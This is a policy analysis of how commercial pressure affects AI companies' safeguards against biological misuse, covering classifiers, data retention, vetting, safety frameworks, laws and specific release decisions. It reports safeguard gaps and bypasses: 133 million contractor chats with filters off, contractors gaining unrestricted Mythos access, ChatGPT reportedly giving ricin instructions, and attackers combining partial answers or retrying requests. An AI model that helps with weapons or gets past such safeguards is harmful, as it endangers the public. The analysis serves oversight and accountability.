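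Safe completions work best when the innocent user and the attacker need different levels of detail. They help much less when a vaccine researcher needs the same dangerous detail an attacker would. A patient attacker might also piece together several partial answers that each looked harmless. Safe completions therefore reduce the cost of false alarms, but companies still need classifiers and vetting.

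Anthropic's rerouting of questions to a weaker model is another compromise between answering and refusing. How much this disadvantages users depends on how much worse the weaker model is, so the disadvantage will grow if Anthropic improves its leading model faster than the weaker one.

### Keeping customers' conversations

Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, so a company has to keep records to find it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Many business customers had agreements that Anthropic would keep nothing, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the new policy overrode those agreements. Anthropic said the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

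The day after Anthropic launched the model, Microsoft, which resells it, told its employees not to use it for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026). Some outside testers also refused to run their private questions on it. Nobody has published a figure for the sales Anthropic lost.

Within three months Anthropic had offered an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches the records for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons, and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though customers may have to pay their cloud provider for storage.

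Competition may have influenced the change. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* points out that a month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own way to monitor use without keeping customers' data. But Anthropic says it designed its system with more than 100 customers, which suggests that the work began before OpenAI's announcement.

The change also left a temporary gap in misuse detection. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day retention was still the default in November 2026, but eligible customers could use Fable with no retention until the new system was ready. By Anthropic's reasoning, it can't effectively detect misuse spread over many sessions without stored records. Real-time classifiers still screen these customers' requests. The customers are mostly established businesses, so the most likely danger is a dishonest employee or an attacker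 who steals an employee's login.

Once the new system is running, no one at Anthropic has to review the alarms. That suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee, but it would work badly if the people receiving the alarms were involved in the misuse.

Many business customers value safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* quotes a long list of them, and *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes security chiefs at Databricks and Stripe who supported even the original retention rule. Anthropic chose these quotations, and most praise control over data or protection from hackers. Customers who adopt the system for those reasons also get monitoring for biological misuse, so their demand can support a safeguard that few of them would pay for separately.

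### Vetted biologists as customers

Trusted access lets a company earn money from researchers its safeguards would otherwise block. Drug companies are valuable customers, and Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* quotes executives from AstraZeneca and Genmab. Approved researchers can use Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed this access with the US government, and in September 2026 only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

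Anthropic doesn't charge extra for the looser safeguards. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic can therefore recover the cost of vetting only through additional use.

Suppose that Anthropic spends $5,000 to vet an organisation and that half of what the organisation then pays is profit. A drug company that uses a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month pays $16,000 a month, so Anthropic would recover the cost of vetting in the first month. A university laboratory that uses 1% as much pays $160 a month, so recovering the cost would take more than five years. A company that considered only profit would vet large firms first and leave small laboratories with the restricted model.

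Companies that sell access are also tempted to approve too many applicants. Each approval brings in revenue, while a bad one may cause no visible harm for years, or at all. The temptation is strongest with large customers, because refusing one could also cost the company sales of its other products.

### Which costs tempt a company to loosen controls

A company can recover the cost of a safeguard most easily when improving it also improves the product. More accurate classifiers bring back users who were tired of false alarms, and a private way to store records brings back regulated businesses. Anthropic announced such changes, along with lower prices, in September 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the new pattern for releasing a model. Companies would then gain a competitive advantage by making safeguards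 less of a nuisance.

Customers rarely notice when a company catches more attackers, so they would not reward it for doing so. A company that needed to save money could run its classifiers on only part of its traffic, exempt an important customer or accept a higher miss rate. Computing costs are the easiest to cut this way, since users would notice only a slightly faster service. False alarms create more pressure to weaken safeguards, because customers complain about them and loosening a classifier is quicker than retraining it.

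After each change to a classifier, outside testers could check whether it had become more accurate or just looser by giving the old and new versions the same private set of dangerous and innocent requests. If the company published both error rates, customers could see whether blocking fewer innocent requests had also meant missing more dangerous ones.

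## What company policies and laws allow

A company that wants to loosen a safeguard or release a riskier model has to consider its own written policy. These policies began as voluntary promises, and each company interprets and amends its own. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that break their published frameworks, so some of what the policies say is now legally enforceable.

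### OpenAI's rules for a High model

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to release a model rated High for biology only if security controls protect the weights from theft and safeguards against misuse "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Staff make their case in a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm and the safeguards against each, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk. Staff can argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. For a public chatbot, they have to rely mostly on refusals and monitoring, but for GPT-Rosalind-6 they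 can also rely on the vetting of its users.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't specify how small the risk remaining after safeguards must be. Suppose a novice's chance of making a weapon is 1 in 1,000 without the model, 3 in 1,000 with the model but no safeguards, and 1.5 in 1,000 with the model and its safeguards. OpenAI could call those safeguards sufficient or insufficient without contradicting its policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, argues that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

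OpenAI promises independent testing only if it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. It also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a major model, though it may redact them.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises and cannot "filibuster" a release. In November 2026 OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside customers get it. The company said these requirements slow down releases. But it did not commit to reviewing its decisions with the advisory group, saying only that they "may be reviewed" with it.

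AI models can advance faster than a company updates its safety policy. Much of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks on 1 September 2026, apparently before finishing the rewrite.

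### When a rival releases a less protected model

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

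If OpenAI's safeguards missed 1% of dangerous requests and those of an equally capable rival model missed 50%, OpenAI could let its own miss rate rise to 40% and still be more protective than the rival. Whether the clause permits this depends on what attackers would do, which OpenAI judges itself. The change would add little risk if all attackers knew about the rival's model and could easily use it. But if half of them would only ever try ChatGPT, it would add a lot of risk, and the clause would forbid it.

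The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival's prevents one kind of downward spiral. If two companies both had this clause, the less careful one couldn't cite the other's release to relax its safeguards, because they would already be weaker. However, both could drop almost to the level of the least careful developer in the market, which might have no policy. The risk from repeated changes could also add up if OpenAI compared each change only with the risk just before it.

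Rivals' models can also influence ordinary release decisions. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it is supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The conditions in the framework's competition clause don't apply to this judgment. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI more likely to approve a model in a borderline case, without formally lowering its requirements.

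### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance theory, which examines what an object or text enables people to do, to analyse which actions OpenAI's framework requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. They also compared the risks it covers with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible harms from AI.

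One analysis found that OpenAI's safety framework asks the company to evaluate only a small minority of AI risks. According to the analysis, the framework also encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for enabling severe harm and allows its chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The gap in coverage matters little for biological attacks because biology is one of the three areas OpenAI's framework covers. The finding about "Medium" capabilities needs some care because OpenAI removed that label from the 2025 version. But a model judged to fall just short of High can still be sold without the safeguards that High requires.

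Most importantly, the policy gives the chief executive the final say on whether safeguards are sufficient, so a chief executive who released a poorly protected model could claim to have followed the policy.

The framework partly addresses this criticism. The board can reverse a decision, any employee can request a summary of the test results or report a suspected breach, and OpenAI has to publish its reasoning. These rules do not guarantee any particular safeguard, but they make a reckless release harder to hide. A company can also be much more careful than its rules require, so one cannot predict what executives will do from a literal reading of its policy.

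### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's early policies made a firmer promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

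Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps the new structure, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic explains the change as a collective-action problem, because the public's safety depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the company argues, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

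One objection is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. If every developer waits for the others, none pauses. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic's wider strategy of staying at the frontier and setting a good example. He argues that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence too, and calls even Anthropic's standard of good practice "woefully inadequate".

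The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic staff member pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones.

For biological misuse, Anthropic's argument justifies less than it might for AI development as a whole, because a company can keep a model from helping an attacker without stopping training. It can block dangerous biology questions and sell the rest of the product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and so keep most of its revenue and its place at the frontier.

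In its current policy, Anthropic still promises to keep protections against known biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. It also expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry, which is that individuals and small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic promises less for novel weapons, which it describes as able to cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. It promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded, well-staffed team should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic doesn't say it expects to meet that standard itself.

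### Who must approve a comparison with rivals

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether their benefits justify those dangers. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it analyzes that model separately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

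The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic uses this argument at all while considering the industry-wide risk high, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

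OpenAI's competition clause requires the company to remain more protective than the rival it cites. Anthropic's procedure involves more people but doesn't limit how far the company can reduce its safeguards. For biology, its only minimum is a separate promise to maintain ASL-3 protections.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations involving what it calls "highly capable" models. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

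A model is "highly capable" under this policy only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, so a model could cross both of Anthropic's biological thresholds without triggering either promise.

The promises would also be hard to trigger in today's market. One requires clear evidence that no rival is close, which Anthropic will seldom have because the median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks. The other requires good evidence that every competitor has strong safety measures, so one careless company would release Anthropic from it. If five competitors were each independently 90% likely to have such measures, all five would have them only 59% of the time.

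After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. In November it used that freedom to postpone the early training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei called this a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because the company is free to pause but not required to, this protection depends on its leaders wanting to be careful.

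Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Some revisions strengthened outside oversight. The July revision, however, requires Anthropic to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic said that some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The board approves changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic can therefore change a rule before an awkward decision, but it must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

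Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are explicitly not hard commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this as completed on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal at least had a deadline and a comparison with outsiders that the company could have lost.

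The October roadmap also includes a plan for a new policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That policy could restore some of what version 3.0 removed.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' policies also take competition into account. The table uses the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

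| Company | Trigger | Required action | Exception for competition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with limited resources serious help towards a mass-casualty attack | Make an adequate safety case before general release | The company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | A corporate governance body |
| Meta | The model gives significant help with a catastrophic scenario (High) or uniquely enables one (Critical) | Withhold a High model until the risk falls; stop developing a Critical one | No separate clause, but "uniquely" leaves out help available elsewhere | Senior leaders |

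Meta's wording makes the comparison with rivals part of the threshold. If another company's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it and so was not Critical. Meta would not need to invoke or announce an exception. Google DeepMind's exception is more visible, but it lacks conditions like OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival.

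xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) took a different approach and set a target for the finished product. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders can check a target like this more easily than a judgment about "meaningful" help. But it allows a lot of failures: if 5% of requests succeeded independently, an attacker who tried 20 versions of a request would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

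### What each law can do

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Of the measures below, only the EU's lets a regulator take a model off the market.

| Measure | Can it stop a release? | What it asks of developers | Penalty or incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
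| California SB 53 | No | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | No | Seek voluntary certification from an approved private body | Some protection in injury lawsuits |
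| White House accord | No | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

#### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

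Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess. Under the code, a company should go ahead with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. The company still makes the first judgment, as it does under its own policy, but a regulator can now challenge that judgment.

The maximum fine depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. That is close to the $130 million in profit it would lose from a four-week delay in the earlier invented example. The maximum for 2027 will be at least $1 billion, because Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone was $33.24 billion.

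Losing the European market could hurt a company far more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from the EU (an invented figure), a three-month ban on all its models there would cost it about $3.4 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. The threat of a ban is therefore serious for hosted models, though a company could keep selling them outside Europe. It is much weaker for open weights that people have already downloaded.

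#### California

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people but did little other harm would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's.

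The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company fails to follow its own framework. Anthropic earned about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty alone would not persuade a company to buy the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example. A finding that a company broke its own rules could cost it more, because victims could use the finding as evidence of negligence and shareholders could claim that the company had misled them.

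Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. It is easier to prove that a developer exceeded the miss rate it promised for its classifier than to prove that its safeguards were not "appropriate". A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic both address legal requirements in documents separate from their main policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. It said that its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic covers the definitions in California's SB 53 in separate documents. A company that breaks a promise found only in its main policy may therefore not be breaking the law.

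SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would change a company's legal exposure without giving the state power over releases. It would let approved private bodies certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get some protection against lawsuits by injured people. Strict certification could encourage companies to adopt good safeguards. But certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to be lax, and lax certification would further reduce the share of harm that developers bear.

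#### New York

The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature's original version would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. New York will get information about dangerous models and can fine companies that withhold it, but the state won't be able to stop a release.

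#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and give a board committee responsibility for oversight, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could still release a model even if an auditor revealed that the company had broken its own policy.

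In November, Amodei went further and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, and for stronger risk assessments that also cover models used only inside the companies, Scripps News reported. On the same day, OpenAI asked for shared safety thresholds, partly so that careful companies would not suffer commercially, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. Such rules would address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause promise. But a company gives up much less by supporting them than by pausing alone, so these statements are weak evidence of what either company would sacrifice without a law.

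### Federal powers and reporting suspicious users

No general federal law in the United States requires a licence to release an AI model. The government can use older powers, such as export controls, as it did in a June 2026 directive.

Federal law doesn't appear to impose a general duty on AI companies to report users who seek help with biological weapons. It does require online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. The law on electronic communications allows, but doesn't require, a company to give a user's messages to the authorities if it believes someone's life is in immediate danger.

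SB 53's reporting rules mainly cover stolen weights, models that escape control, and harm that has already happened. If a classifier blocks a user who asks for help with a pathogen, nothing has gone wrong with the model, so the company has no incident to report under the law.

Company policies also leave room for discretion. OpenAI lists bans and closer contact with law enforcement among its possible safeguards, but says the list is illustrative. Banning a suspicious user protects the company's own product, but unless the company also tells the police, that person can open an account with a rival, which may know nothing about the earlier attempt.

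## Release decisions on hosted models in 2025 and 2026

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had about a week to run the main safety tests on GPT-4o before its launch that May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that some testers now had only days to examine a new model, whereas one person who tested GPT-4 had had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both stories relied heavily on unnamed people, and neither identified a dangerous model that the testing had missed. But a company that allows a week for testing cannot use longer tests, such as Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial.

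### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the capability threshold that requires them. It could still rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model launched the same day with ordinary protections.

OpenAI had released o3 five weeks earlier. The model had outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and OpenAI had added a monitor to block some biological and chemical requests. But OpenAI had not rated o3 High, so its policy did not require the full set of safeguards. In June, its head of safety systems said he was "expecting some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI first applied the High safeguards in July, to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks online. These safeguards included systems that pass suspicious requests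 to experts and closer monitoring for misuse, according to a later article in Fortune (2025). Anthropic therefore paid for about eight weeks for protections that OpenAI, its closest rival, did not yet have.

A short delay or added classifiers would have cost Anthropic a modest amount, far less than withholding its best model altogether. Its revenue averaged about $88 million a week in 2025, so losing 5% of sales during a four-week delay would have cost about $18 million. If running the model cost $400 million a year (a hypothetical figure), classifiers that added 5% to that would have cost $20 million a year.

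No law required these protections, and a company that cared only about the next quarter's profit could have waited for firmer evidence, as OpenAI did. But Anthropic had a published policy, and ignoring it would have embarrassed the company in front of business customers who care about its reputation. So the decision is decent evidence that Anthropic would accept a small disadvantage for the sake of caution before its rivals did. The launch did not show what Anthropic would have done if the protections had not been ready in time.

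Anthropic (2026) described attempts to misuse its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for biology between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, a US broadcaster, reports that some unnamed users attempted research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had less strict safeguards than its newer ones.

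### Eleven months with the classifiers off

The protections that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 had a large gap from the start. Like other developers, Anthropic has contractors chat with its models and judge the answers, then trains later models on those judgments. Its biological classifiers did not run on any of these chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its Risk Report of 14 August.

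*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to models without these filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even people trying to make known weapons. It concluded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

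Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had typed through these platforms for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate tests of the models accounted for another 378, leaving 62 from other sources.

That is a small number for eleven months of traffic. If Sonnet 5 had caught only half of the worrying transcripts outside those two groups, there would still be only about 124. But one capable attacker would be enough for a disaster, and old transcripts don't show what users did afterwards.

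Saving money is a poor explanation for the gap. If each exchange cost 5 cents to produce and classifiers added 5% to that cost, running classifiers on all 133 million exchanges would have cost about $330,000, about what Anthropic earned every 40 minutes in 2025.

Weak oversight explains more of the mistake than commercial incentives do. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. Anthropic gained nothing commercially from the missing logs, which made the mistake much harder to find.

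Incentives may still have prolonged the mistake. If the classifiers had wrongly interrupted thousands of contractors, vendors would have complained and training data would have arrived late. A classifier that never blocks anything draws no complaints, so a company that mostly investigates complaints may not notice for months that one is missing, though it will fix an overactive one quickly.

The gap also undermined Anthropic's risk assessment. Its February 2026 Risk Report examined how easily attackers could find methods of getting past its safeguards, but 50,000 people did not need such a method at the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that in August the company changed its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". He shares Anthropic's main worry that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. He also credits the company for publishing several embarrassing mistakes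 that it could have kept private.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 on much the same reasoning as Anthropic had used for Opus 4. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the version that reasons before answering as High and switched on the safeguards that rating requires.

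In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had given some users dangerous answers after OpenAI improved the chatbot's reasoning in summer 2025. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes the newspaper's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds the newspaper's claims about the risk rating and refusals. The table compares the claims with what OpenAI has said.

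| The Journal's claim | Basis in the news accounts | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of users asked how to make poisons or biological weapons | Conversations that OpenAI detected or otherwise learned of | Most of the requests concerned poisons |
| Some answers were accurate, and simple enough for a high-school student to follow | Unnamed employees, and unnamed people familiar with an expert review | It designs its models to refuse harmful requests and tests them before release |
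| OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025 | The Journal, with no named source | Its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 still treated that model as High |
| Executives told staff that the models should not say "no" too often | The Journal, with no named source | It trains its models to give safe partial answers instead of simply refusing |
| OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but did not alert the authorities | The Journal | It tells the police about dangers it considers credible |

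The reported downgrade is the most serious claim about company incentives, because OpenAI's policy requires the strongest safeguards only for models rated High or above. The claim is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.2 system card. OpenAI may have lowered an internal estimate of the danger remaining after safeguards without changing the public rating. That would be much less alarming than removing the High label to loosen the product's restrictions.

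Summaries of the story also disagree about how often the safeguards failed. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests, while Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian account, describes models that worked largely without restrictions. For example, if 500 people asked, stopping 90% of them would leave 50 with an answer, while stopping 10% would leave 450.

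One case in the Romanian report casts doubt on how OpenAI judges which threats are credible. A user asked how to make the poison ricin and received detailed instructions, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The user later wrote that they intended to kill their parents. OpenAI suspended the account but, the newspaper reported, did not tell the authorities.

OpenAI had a strong commercial incentive to avoid refusing too much. Its GPT-5 card lists health as one of ChatGPT's three most common uses. If 35 million people a week asked about health and the model wrongly refused 1% of them, it would disappoint 350,000 people every week, whereas the Journal counted only hundreds of people making dangerous requests over about a year. The executives' reported reason for wanting fewer refusals was to avoid blocking health researchers. That reason could be sincere, but fewer refusals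 would also help sales, so little can be inferred about their motives from the instruction alone.

The benefit to attackers is also unclear. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots, and the accounts of the Journal's story do not link any of the answers to an attack. OpenAI could also have tightened the safeguards without withdrawing GPT-5. If the Journal's account is accurate, the strongest criticism is that staff kept finding harmful answers after the launch and the company responded too weakly.

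### The restricted releases of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far. Nine days later OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, which was much better at biology, chemistry and designing experiments than the models it sold to the public. Neither company put its new model on general sale. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying an article in TIME, reports that Anthropic gave Mythos to US government agencies and companies that used it to find and fix software flaws, while OpenAI offered Rosalind to organisations with strict internal controls.

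Anthropic worried mainly about hacking with Mythos, although biologists using the model had also written clearly better attack plans. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, thought the leading developers were restricting access because they were sincerely worried. TIME found it unclear why OpenAI had restricted Rosalind in particular. An OpenAI spokesperson said that trusted access let the company give verified users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk.

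A shortage of computing capacity could also lead a company to limit a new model to a few customers, but the company would normally respond by raising its price or serving its biggest customers first. OpenAI instead selected organisations by their controls, which fits caution better than a shortage, though large drug companies would do well under either rule. The October version of Rosalind has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, so an answer should take about as much computing capacity in either product. Scarce capacity therefore cannot explain why OpenAI kept the more permissive version from the public.

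No similar comparison settles the question for Mythos Preview. Anthropic began selling a successor to the public two months later, with classifiers attached. It might have needed that time to build the classifiers, obtain more computing power, or both.

Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity, and it gained politically. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with the company after a dispute over a Pentagon contract. After the Mythos announcement, the White House described a meeting with Amodei as "productive and constructive", and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. Anthropic may not have counted on these political gains when it made the decision.

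Restricted access also makes a model harder to copy. Some open-weight developers train their models on the answers of leading commercial models, a method called distillation. When a company has fewer customers and knows more about them, other developers have fewer chances to collect those answers. This protects the company's lead and also public safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

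The two companies could keep selling their older models, so the restrictions cost them only the extra sales the new ones would have brought. The safety benefit was temporary. Open-weight models had trailed the leading commercial ones by three to seven months, according to Epoch AI, so freely available models might have matched Mythos and Rosalind by the end of the year.

Some unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos soon after its announcement, despite the restrictions. thezvi reports that a few contractors found a way to hold unrestricted conversations with it. Anthropic checked the records and judged the risk from this to be low.

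Biologists outside the United States may have been among those disadvantaged. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that it is harder to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher outside US institutions. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, said that the older practice of refusing risky questions from everyone was frustrating but right.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

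In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users (Anthropic, 2026). It concluded that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic had reworded CB-2 only the previous month, and Mythos 5 seems to come much closer to meeting the old wording than the new, more demanding one. thezvi accuses Anthropic of having "moved some goalposts" and objects that the company gave too much weight to the model's poor strategic judgment. He argues that an attacker might need help with a single missing piece of knowledge, not with strategy.

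Anthropic did not gain much commercially by staying below CB-2, because its policy promises little more for models above that threshold. Anthropic rerouted almost all of Fable 5's biology questions to a weaker model anyway. This fits thezvi's prediction that AI companies will treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold. thezvi also expects companies to adjust or ignore a threshold when they consider a technical breach harmless.

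The August Risk Report roughly estimates the likelihood of a catastrophe from a novel weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to make such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or accidentally releases it at 5% to 20% per decade. If each group makes at most one attempt, these figures imply a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to about ten such groups.

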